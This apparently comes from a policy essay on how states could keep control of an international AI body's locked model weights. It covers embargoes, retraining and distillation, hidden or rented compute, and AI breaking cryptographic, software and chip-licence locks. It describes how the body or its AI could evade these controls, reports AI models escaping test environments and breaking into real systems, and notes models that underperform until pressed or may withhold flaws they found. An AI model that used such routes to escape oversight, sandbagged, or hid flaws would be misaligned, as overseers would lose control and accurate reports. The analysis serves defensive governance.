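The International Space Station is a working example of sites that depend on each other. The American segment supplies electricity to the Russian one, and its gyroscopes normally keep the station pointing the right way. The Russian segment's thrusters take over when the gyroscopes aren't enough. After the US retired its space shuttles in 2011, the station also relied mainly on Russian engines to raise its orbit, which sinks slowly because of drag from the thin air at that height.

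When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US imposed new sanctions. Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency, asked on Twitter who would save the International Space Station from falling on America or Europe if cooperation ended. But Russia continued to provide propulsion for the station, and the US electricity. An American astronaut came home in a Russian capsule in March, as planned. In July, NASA and the Russian agency agreed to carry each other's crews, although Rogozin's successor announced later that month that Russia would leave the project after 2024. The following year, Russia agreed to stay until 2028.

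The arrangement survived a war in which the partners were on opposite sides, which is encouraging for a joint body. If either partner had cut off the other, it would have wrecked its own half of the station and endangered its own crew. The US would face no such penalty if it seized half of the data centres and a complete copy of the weights. It would be restrained in the same way only if its half of the data centres could not run the model alone.

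Mutual dependence also gave both partners a reason to look for alternatives. In June 2022, four months after the invasion, an American Cygnus cargo ship raised the station's orbit, which Cygnus had previously done only as a test. The US had started to replace what Russia provided, though it could not replace everything.

### Chips, lithography machines and spare parts

Some founders could withhold more than their 6.25 per cent of the compute. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips each depend on only one to three companies. By comparison, nuclear exporters control certain goods because they have both civil and military uses, and each of these goods has between six and 59 manufacturers. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors and lasers from Germany. South Korean companies make most of the fast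 memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies chemicals and equipment to chip factories.

Forethought lists a refusal to supply chips or lithography machines among the threats that could persuade the US to join the project. The same threat might later keep the US from seizing it. But Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would not be a founder. The US could also retaliate, because American companies design the leading AI chips and make important parts of ASML's machines.

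An embargo would take a long time to work. If the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines, chip factories would keep using the ones they had for as long as they could maintain them. If the factories stopped delivering chips, data centres would keep using the chips they already had.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long a large stock of AI chips would last without replacements, but a training run at Meta allows a rough one. Avraham and colleagues cite 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, mostly because of faulty chips or memory. If every interruption had permanently destroyed one chip, the stock would have lost about 17 per cent of its chips each year, and half would have been gone after four years. Engineers can fix many such faults by restarting or repairing a machine, so the stock would probably last longer, unless the site ran out of parts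 that many chips share, such as cooling pumps.

At that rate, the American half of a 100,000-chip body would still have 25,000 working chips after four years. In theory, it would take nearly 40 years for that number to fall below the 64 needed to run a single copy of Kimi K3.

Under an embargo, the US would fall behind in computing power long before it ran out. If the world's AI computing power kept doubling every ten months, as NVIDIA's total reportedly has, a fixed stock's share of it would halve in ten months and fall to less than a fifth of its original size in two years. The US could therefore lose its lead in training new models, but it would still have the model it had seized. A government that expected this model to speed up its own research might think two years was enough.

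Forethought's plan would also weaken the threat before anyone could use it. The plan appeals to the US partly because it guarantees priority access to chips, and the project would pay for unusually large training runs. The more chips the other founders help to deliver, the longer the US could manage without them. Those partners could limit this by delivering chips in small lots and keeping spare parts abroad, but the US might reasonably object to hosting half of a project that they had set up so that they could let it break down.

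## Replacing the withheld weights and compute

Even if a joint body gets no new chips, it can do more each year with the ones it has, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. This also weakens the founders' control over the weights, since a body that can't unlock its old model can train a similar one with less compute than the first one took.

### Training the model again

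If the founders withhold their shares of the key but the body keeps its staff, data, code and chips, it can repeat the training run. A run that originally took 100 days might take 33 days on the same chips a year later if training efficiency has tripled, or ten days if it has improved tenfold. The second model also takes less research because the body's staff already know which experiments worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments rather than final training runs.

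The body may not have to train a replacement from the beginning. If somebody saved a copy on day 80 of a 100-day training run, only 20 days of training remain. If the body lacks only some of the layers, replacing them may also take less training than starting again, as Martic and colleagues found with smaller networks.

Distillation often takes even less compute. It trains a new model, the student, to imitate the answers of an existing one, the teacher. The body needs the teacher's answers but not its weights, and if the teacher has been in service, the body probably has them on file. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, according to Epoch AI. One copy of a model writing 400 tokens per second produces that many in 116 days, and ten copies do so in less than two weeks. At four characters per token, the text takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on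 a memory stick.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from the Qwen2.5 family, which Alibaba had already released. The table gives their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Weights used for each token | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
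| Second student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Third student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Training takes roughly six calculations per weight per token. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second, 64 of them could train the largest student on 4 billion tokens in about eight hours.

These student models started with a good deal of knowledge, and a few tests can overstate their abilities. Epoch AI thinks distillation could bring a model close to the frontier across a broad range of tasks with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Reasoning models usually also have to learn by trial and error, which takes more compute.

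In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts don't think distillation is the only reason the companies are catching up.

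Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of the cost of catching up. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's combined index of test results and GPT-5 scores 150, a difference well within the margin of error. K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations to train. A speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about 11 times as many. At the chip speed above and an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, the two training runs would cost about $10 million and $115 million.

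Experiments, staff and data would add a lot to the $10 million. The NSA, CISA and FBI consider DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. They also list GPT-5 among the models Moonshot distilled, so K2.5 may have been cheap partly because GPT-5 already existed.

Withholding the weights therefore delays the body and makes it pay for a second model. If the body keeps its compute, the delay might be a few weeks with distillation and a few months without it. The founders would also face a new model they had never tested.

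The states would gain more time by locking up a model that nobody had used, because there would be no answers to distil. Outsiders would also find it harder to catch up with such a model. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they derive from the US, for example by distillation or smuggling. The companies would lose some of what they derive from the US if the leading model stayed locked up.

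The delay could be much longer for someone without a large stock of chips, such as a director whom the founders have shut out of the data centres. How much longer depends on how quickly the amount of compute needed falls.

### The erosion formula

Suppose that a capability now requires *C* calculations and that the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year. After *t* years it is *C* ÷ *r*<sup>*t*</sup>. A body that controls a fraction *f* of the original requirement can act alone once *C* ÷ *r*<sup>*t*</sup> has fallen to *f* × *C*, which happens after

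*t* = ln(1/*f*) ÷ ln(*r*)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. With 1 per cent of the compute and a requirement that falls threefold each year, this is 4.61 ÷ 1.10, or about 4.2 years.

Estimates of *r* vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses 3, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets about 1.6 by holding data and model size fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes better data and refinement after the main training stage, and gives a best estimate of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

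MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers only the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute. From 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on the method of averaging. MIRI expects a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

| Estimate | *r* | Years until 1 per cent of the compute is enough |
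|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 9.8 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6 | 2.6–6.6 |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3 | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2–50) | 2.0 (1.2–6.6) |
| MIRI | 20 (2–200) | 1.5 (0.9–6.6) |

The higher estimates are probably more relevant to the founders, because they include gains from better data and distillation, which the body could use too. But they are based on few models. Using only GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 would give an *r* of about 170.

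A body with little compute may also benefit less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. These experiments were far smaller than a training run using one per cent of GPT-5's estimated compute, or 6.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, so it is unclear how much a body limited to that scale would lose.

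The wait is shorter if the body can keep replacing its chips. The performance that the same money buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which cuts the wait from 4.2 years to 3.4. The body can also finish sooner by planning a longer run. If it has 1 per cent of the chips needed for a 100-day run but trains for a year instead, it can start after three years and finish after four, about six months sooner than if it had waited until it could do the run in 100 days.

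A US government that had seized half of the compute would barely have to wait. It could train for 200 days instead of 100, rather than wait the 7.6 months that the formula gives if *r* is 3.

The formula gives the time the body would need to reach today's capabilities, but others would keep advancing during that time. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year. If that continued for 4.2 years, they would use about 850 times as much compute as now. The body would then be far behind, and could hardly become the unelected world government that MacAskill and rosehadshar worry about. But if today's models could already help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the body would still gain that ability, however far ahead others were.

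### When AI does the research

AI may increase *r* by doing more of the research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

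If research goes *s* times as fast, a year brings *s* years' worth of progress, and the formula becomes

*t* = ln(1/*f*) ÷ (*s* × ln(*r*))

Doubling the speed halves the wait from 4.2 years to 2.1. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the speed, the wait would be 3.2 to 1.4 years.

This is a rough use of METR's figure, which covers all the improvement in Anthropic's models, not only gains in efficiency. Anthropic also had far more compute than a joint body would have after its members cut it off. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

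It is unclear whether AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of an economic model to data from four AI companies and got conflicting answers. Progress might also be slow, even with millions of automated researchers, if nobody could divide the work among them and combine the results, according to a summary of a July report on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no such bottleneck at Anthropic.

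In the worst case for the founders, *r* would keep rising. If each doubling of research effort more than doubled the efficiency of AI software, AIs doing the research could speed up their own improvement without new chips. Epoch AI reviews estimates both above and below that threshold. If the founders locked up the body's best model, the body would at least have to do its research with a weaker one.

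### Running without training

The erosion formula is about training, but running a finished model takes far less compute. Moonshot recommends 64 chips to run Kimi K3. If those were H100s, they would need about seven years to repeat the training of the smaller K2.5 and about 80 years to repeat that of GPT-5. So a hidden room with that many chips would be almost useless for training a frontier model, but it could run one that somebody else had trained.

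Replacing the withheld compute also takes fewer chips over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold of that. At the threefold rate, a capability that takes 64 chips today would take about seven in two years.

The body could replace the withheld weights with an openly released model. The best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily. Many users already accept the difference. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July, the five most used models on OpenRouter,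 a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and openly released.

A locked model thus loses much of its value once a similar one is free to download. Forethought's body would have a longer lead than most, because it would train with perhaps ten times as much compute as anyone else. If *r* is 3, others with a fixed amount of compute would need about two years to match its model. If their training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would need about ten months. It is less certain that they would then release the weights. Epoch AI describes some companies that have switched from open to closed releases and others that have switched from closed to open.

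The body could also pay another company for access to its model, in which case the body would need no chips of its own. But the company could cut off that access, so the body would depend on the company instead of the states.

### Hidden, rented and home-made chips

To train a model of its own without the members' consent, the body would need much more than one room of computers. A body with large revenues could afford one per cent of Anthropic's recent spending on compute, which is about $100 million a quarter, but it would have to get the payments past its auditors.

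The joint body could rent the chips through other companies. A developer can split a training run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a small job, which Kryś and colleagues call "compute structuring." Providers that shared information might notice the traffic between the parts. In one run over the internet, however, the sites exchanged results only every 38 minutes, and a developer could lengthen the interval to hide the pattern. Kryś and colleagues add that such methods don't reduce the total compute a run needs.

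A friendly government could help the joint body replace the compute that other states withhold. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) expects that states may stockpile chips if they see restrictions coming, and that some will refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Smuggled chips are harder to trace because they leave few formal records.

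Designing a chip is quicker than building a factory to make it. Google designed, built and installed its first AI chip in about 15 months, but it relied on an outside manufacturer, as most chip designers do. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024, even though it already knew the process and could buy the machines. Barnett points out that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, so a body that also had to invent its own machines would probably need far longer.

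By the time a factory like TSMC's opened, the body might no longer need the factory's chips to reach today's capabilities. With an *r* of 3, the compute required for those capabilities would fall by a factor of 140 in four and a half years. Home-made chips would matter more if the body wanted to stay at the frontier. A more immediate problem is that the body could send an unlicensed design to an existing factory and might have its chips within two years.

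### Making substitution harder

The founders could limit how much compute the body may own or rent outside their control. Because the formula is logarithmic, each tenfold reduction adds the same amount of time. Cutting the body's private compute from 1 per cent of the requirement to 0.1 per cent adds 2.1 years if *r* is 3, or one year if it is 10. But with each further tenfold cut, inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters.

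Fixed limits on training runs also lose their effect as training becomes more efficient. Forethought would require approval for runs above 10<sup>27</sup> calculations, about 15 times the number estimated for GPT-5. To cover the same capabilities four years later, the limit would have to fall to about 10<sup>25</sup> if the computation they require shrinks by a factor of *r* = 3 each year, and to 10<sup>23</sup> if *r* = 10. Ansari lists another way around such limits, which is to train a student model below the limit from a teacher model far above it.

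A register of chips would help enforce a limit on outside compute. Aarne and Petrie would also register chip factories and data centres, and have intelligence agencies search for cheats. They suggest locking the machines that make security processors, so that an international representative would have to authorise any design change. The founders could ask for the same lock at factories that make AI chips, which would stop the body from ordering unlicensed chips. This seems the most useful of the replies for training, because so few factories make advanced chips, but it would do little about 64 chips that somebody bought years ago.

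Inspectors have some tools for finding undeclared compute. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but only when nobody is trying to deceive it. Infrared cameras can detect a large data centre by its heat. Nobody has published how often power monitoring gives false alarms. Meters inside the chips would be better, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If *r* is 3, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of 420 to 6,600 over those five and a half to eight years.

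Barnett would slow *r* itself by restricting research on general AI capabilities and interviewing researchers about their work. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a government would notice if many of them disappeared to work on a secret project. But the founders would set up the joint body partly to do this research, and interviews would reveal little if AI did the research.

That leaves custody of the data and code. Data may be worth locking up. Epoch AI suspects that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions. If losing its data made training ten times as expensive, the body would need another 2.1 years at an *r* of 3. The files are also large, since twenty trillion tokens of text would take up about 80 terabytes, some 50 times as much as Kimi K3. But the most valuable exercises might be only a small part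 of that, and the body has to be able to read all the data during training.

Withholding code gives states less leverage over the joint body, because its staff remember how the code works and AI helps people to rewrite it. On another chart in Epoch AI's collection, the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex added very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2 per cent to 8 per cent in a year.

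The founders should also lock up or delete the model's old answers, since the body could use them to train a replacement model by distillation. The founders would have to arrange this before the service opened, and the body could still ask its customers for the answers they had kept.

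## What capable AI does to codes, software and hardware locks

Locking up the original model's old answers slows the body down only if it has to train a replacement. If the body's AI could break the lock on the original, the body would have the weights the same day. How likely that is depends on whether the lock relies on a code, software or a physical barrier. In 2026, AI became very good at attacking codes and software, but there is much less evidence that it helps against physical barriers.

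### HAWK and AES

HAWK is a message-signing method designed to withstand quantum computers. It had reached the third round of a NIST contest, and experts had examined it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview then found a previously unknown weakness in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography.

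The weakness halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, finding a private key is now expected to take 2<sup>38</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>64</sup>, a reduction by a factor of 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break. Doubling the key length would restore the intended strength but remove much of HAWK's appeal.

The same model improved an attack on AES, the cipher that would probably protect the stored weights. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study shortened versions to judge the full cipher's safety margin. Against seven rounds, the new attack is 200 to 800 times as fast as the previous best. But the attacker would have to get the defender to encrypt about 2<sup>105</sup> messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. The attack also doesn't work on all ten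 rounds, and AES with a 256-bit key uses 14.

In the AES work, the model first replied that nobody could improve on the existing attacks, and it produced new ideas only after a researcher pressed it. A tester who accepted the first reply would have badly underestimated the model. The model took about a week to devise the attack, while two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

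According to Anthropic, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers only a year earlier. The founders might want their licensed chips to stay locked for five years.

### Weaknesses in codes that people use

In December 2026, companies and governments disclosed weaknesses in codes that are in use, unlike HAWK, which nobody had deployed, and seven-round AES, which nobody uses to protect data.

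On 2 December the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, and two other US government offices announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. In a separate advisory, quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA still told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum codes, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), *Feds*, the accompanying guidance was to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that many websites use.

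Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the flaws while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so better programming would not fix them. The companies said the flaws do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

None of these statements names a code. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, which he says received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects RSA and elliptic curves, the main older families of public-key codes. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thinks 256-bit elliptic curves may be broken, but he is inferring this from the NSA's guidance (Constantin 2026, *Prince*).

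Newspapers have reported more specific claims from unnamed sources. The *New York Times* reported that the weakness affects a "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography, that Anthropic had known of it since at least October and that OpenAI reproduced it in November. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, summarises that report and adds that outsiders don't know how severe the weakness is. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also without naming sources, writes that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, a joint body would be unusually well placed to crack encryption, because it would have more computing power than anyone else.

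On 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, which are the replacements for older codes. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. The joint statement describes the weaknesses in older codes as unrelated to this work.

### What each lock assumes

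Elliptic-curve codes work on the same principle as the earlier example with powers of 2 modulo 23. Anyone can calculate the public number from the private one, but going backwards is supposed to take far too long. If AI found a fast way to go backwards, some of the founders' locks would fail completely, while others would be unaffected.

| Device | What it assumes | What happens if the assumption fails |
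|---|---|---|
| Shamir's shares | Nothing about the attacker's computing power | Does not apply |
| Joint decryption with a public key | The public-key code holds | The file key can be recovered without any founder |
| Encrypted file of weights | AES or a similar cipher holds | Every copy of the file becomes readable |
| Homomorphic encryption | Problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, stay hard | The body can read the weights |
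| Sealed hardware | The manufacturer's signatures hold | A false machine can obtain the file key |
| Security blocks | The signature method in the circuits holds | Anyone who breaks it can license the chips for as long as they last |
| Guarantee processor | The signatures on licences and updates hold | False licences work until the founders install a new key |
| Host state's power switch | No code, if officials operate it by hand | Does not apply |

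No advance in mathematics can break Shamir's secret sharing itself, because five shares of a key that needs six contain no information about it. But some of the additions that make the scheme practical depend on a calculation being too hard to reverse. The published numbers that let founders check their shares are calculated from the key, so an attacker who could reverse the calculation would need no shares. In 1991 the cryptographer Torben Pedersen described a version whose published numbers reveal nothing about the key, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. His version relies on a hard calculation only to stop a dishonest dealer from handing out bad shares.

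Joint decryption is harder to repair. It encrypts each file key with the founders' public key, and an attacker who could calculate the matching private key could decrypt the weights even if all nine founders refused. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A joint body would already store the encrypted weights and file keys, so it would not need to collect them. Switching to a new encryption method would protect new models but not existing copies of old ones.

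The founders could avoid this problem by doing without the public key. The machine that encrypts a model could split the file key directly by Shamir's method and send each founder a share. Every new version would need new shares, but a thousand shares of 32 bytes take up only 32 kilobytes. Each share could be encrypted with a one-time pad, which scrambles a message with an equally long string of random numbers that is never used again. Without those numbers, neither more computing power nor a breakthrough in mathematics would reveal the share. A courier could deliver a gigabyte of them in advance, enough for 31 million shares. The model file itself would still depend on AES for its security.

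Chip licences are more exposed. Petrie's main design fixes an elliptic-curve public key in each security block. Dividing the matching private key among nine states would not stop an attacker who calculated it, because the attacker would not need to steal any state's share.

Petrie's proposed mix of blocks, some with other signature algorithms and some with no cryptography, would limit the damage. An attacker would have to defeat every kind of block, since a chip gives wrong results if any kind lacks a licence. The blocks without cryptography share secret random bits with the founders. Better mathematics doesn't reveal those bits, but somebody might steal the founders' list of them. If a tenth of the billion blocks on 100,000 chips worked this way, each with its own 10,000 bits, the list would be 125 gigabytes, and the founders would need it at every renewal.

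Post-quantum signatures would take more space. An elliptic-curve signature is typically 64 bytes, while the shortest under ML-DSA, one of NIST's new standards, is 2,420 bytes. The signatures for a billion licences would grow from 64 gigabytes to 2.4 terabytes, and each block would probably need a larger circuit to check them.

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats the ability to replace a code, rather than trust in any single code, as the new measure of readiness. The guarantee processor is better than the security blocks by this measure because it can accept new keys. But it recognises genuine updates by their signatures, so if someone has already broken the signature method, a false update may arrive before a genuine one. The founders could require every update, from the start, to carry two signatures made with unrelated methods.

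Sealed hardware has a similar problem. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA have all used elliptic-curve signatures for attestation. If an attacker could forge those signatures, a register of approved chips would no longer protect the founders, because the attacker could imitate a registered chip without touching it. The founders would have to stop unlocking models until the manufacturers had replaced the signatures, which for some chips might mean replacing the chip itself.

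### Software and networks

Attackers seldom have to break a code, because they can exploit mistakes in the programs that use it. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in almost every program its researchers tested it on, including several major cryptography libraries. The programs that split keys, load weights into sealed machines and check licences could contain similar flaws.

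On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network was hardened, and the institute had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

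The conditions favoured the attackers. Nobody was defending the network, the models ran without their usual safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A government office with alert security staff would be harder for outsiders to break into. But the joint body's AI would have some of the same advantages in its own data centre. It would start with some access, its managers could remove the safeguards, and the people on duty might be on its side.

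In 2026, models from several AI companies also left their test environments and broke into real systems belonging to other organisations.

The low cost makes it practical to attack all the founders at once. At $168 per attempt, an attacker could try each of the nine offices 100 times for about $150,000. The rule requiring six shares helps much less once the individual offices become weak:

| Chance of breaking into each office | Chance of getting at least six of nine shares |
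|---|---|
| 10% | 0.006% |
| 30% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 73% |
| 90% | 99% |

The table assumes that the offices are compromised independently of one another, which is optimistic if one model can use what it learned at the first office against the other eight.

A network attack can't reach a share that a founder keeps on paper in a safe. Only four of the nine founders need to store their shares this way, because an attacker on the network could then collect at most five shares, one too few to unlock the model. At least one of those four founders would have to take part in every unlocking, which is a small burden for a model that the body unlocks a few times a year.

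Licences are harder to keep off the network, because the founders' machines might have to sign a billion of them every week. An official could use a storage drive to carry the chips' numbers to an isolated signing machine, but the body would have prepared the data on the drive, and that data might exploit a flaw in the signing software. The computers that would automatically approve sealed machines would face the same risk. Automation would make both systems practical, but it would also give the body's AI a chance to attack them every day.

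### Laboratories, tools and time

Nobody seems to have published a test of how well AI can carry out a physical attack on a chip from start to finish, but AI does help with parts of the work. In 2016 Houssem Maghrebi, Thibault Portigliatti and Emmanuel Prouff found that neural networks could recover keys from measurements of a device more efficiently than the older statistical methods they tried. Researchers have also trained networks to recognise circuits in microscope images. A model that can plan experiments and interpret the results would presumably save a laboratory more time, though nobody has measured how much.

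This hardly matters for today's sealed servers, because researchers have already defeated them with cheap equipment. It matters more for enclosures that destroy their secrets when someone opens them, and for Petrie's thousands of scattered blocks.

The scattered blocks protect a chip well only if engineers sometimes make mistakes when altering them. AI could make mistakes rarer by guiding the tool more precisely or noticing errors sooner. If it raised the chance of altering each block safely from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, an engineer would succeed with 37 per cent of chips instead of one in 22,000.

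If each alteration took ten minutes, which is only a guess, one machine working day and night would still need 69 days to unlock a chip with 10,000 blocks. Unlocking the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would take that machine 12 years, but a government with 50 such machines could finish in about three months. Both estimates exclude the time spent on chips ruined in the process.

AI can't speed up physical work as easily as it speeds up the search for a software flaw. A thousand copies of a model can examine a program at the same time and lose almost nothing when an attempt fails, whereas a failed attempt on a chip can destroy it, and each laboratory has limited instruments and trained people. These limits help the founders against the AI itself, which would need human help, and probably against the body's managers, who would have to buy unusual equipment without anyone noticing.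 They help much less against a host government, which may already have the laboratories and can seize thousands of chips to practise on.

If an AI studying the plans found a design flaw that every enclosure shared, a laboratory might have to develop an attack only once and could then repeat it quickly on other enclosures. The founders would have to give their own AI the same plans and enough time to look for such a flaw before the factory made the first chip.

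### AI for the defence

The discovery about HAWK also helped defenders, because it came before anyone relied on the scheme. Such an examination costs $100,000, or 0.02 per cent of the cost of a $500 million training run. The founders could therefore afford to have AI attack every code and program in their locks before using them, and again each time a stronger model appeared.

Finding a flaw first helps defenders only if they can repair it in time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum codes in the first half of 2027, with the critical systems moved earlier. If the press reports are right, that could be eight months after Anthropic learned of the weakness. Both companies are rich, have excellent engineers and knew exactly what was wrong, so nine governments would probably need longer.

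The founders could ask for proof that small programs are free of certain kinds of mistakes. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof covered 8,700 lines of code and took about 20 person-years, including the work on tools. AI that is good at mathematics should make such proofs take much less work. The program that combines shares and the circuit that checks a licence are small enough to be good candidates, but an entire AI chip is not.

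The founders also don't have to trust whoever wrote a computer-checked proof. Even the joint body's own AI could write it, because a short, well-tested program checks every step. People would still have to read the specification, since a program can perfectly meet a bad one. The seL4 proof also assumed that the hardware worked correctly, so a similar proof for a licence check would not cover an attacker who disturbs the chip's voltage.

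Diverse designs protect against undiscovered flaws. Suppose that two signature methods each have a 10 per cent chance of failing during a chip's life, independently of each other. If the chip requires both signatures, an attacker can forge a licence only if both methods fail, which has a 1 per cent chance. If the chip accepts either one for convenience, the chance is 19 per cent. Pairing an old method with a new one makes sense because a new scheme can pass years of review with a serious flaw, as HAWK did. It is doubtful that the two would fail independently, though, because in a single autumn Anthropic's models reportedly found both a weakness in elliptic curves and a theoretical attack on the codes meant to replace them.

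### Whose AI is better

All these defences work best if the founders' AI is about as good as the attacker's. That is unlikely under Forethought's plan, because the body would carry out the largest training runs and could refuse to let its members do large runs of their own. Its best model would therefore be better than any the states had.

Even a short delay could be serious. An AI model first defeated the UK institute's small network eight months before one defeated its hardest network. A state whose defensive AI was eight months out of date might have searched for weaknesses with a model that could defeat only the small network, while the attacker's model could defeat both.

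The founders could borrow the body's model to attack their own locks. Their experts could confirm each flaw it reported, but a report of no flaws would be unreliable, since the model or the people running it might have kept one back. The AES work showed that a model may also miss something simply because nobody pushed it to try harder. The founders would do better to test each new model themselves before the body put it into service, using an isolated copy of the locks. They would have to unlock the weights for the test, so the old locks would need to hold until the test was over.

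The smaller founders might also lack people who can run such tests. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only US federal agency that can test the top models this way. Britain has its AI Security Institute, but the other founders might have to rely on findings from Britain or from the US, the member that Forethought's locks are mainly meant to restrain.

The December disclosures gave the US this kind of head start. Anthropic and OpenAI promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to publish and when. According to VandeHei, the private conversations began in the summer, months before the public warning. Tangermann cites a later Reuters report that the NSA is considering sweeping restrictions on AI research into code-breaking, including security clearances for the companies' employees. In a joint body, a similar delay could mean that the US knew how to open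 a lock several months before its partners did. The founders could agree that whoever finds a weakness in their locks must tell all nine governments at once. The US would have a strong reason to refuse, because other countries use the same codes to protect secrets that the NSA wants to read.

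## Whether key-holding states would judge well and refuse in time

The founders would rely on others for much more than news about broken codes. Before unlocking a model, each founder would want to know what the model can do, and the organisation asking for the key knows the most about that.

### What a key-holder needs to know

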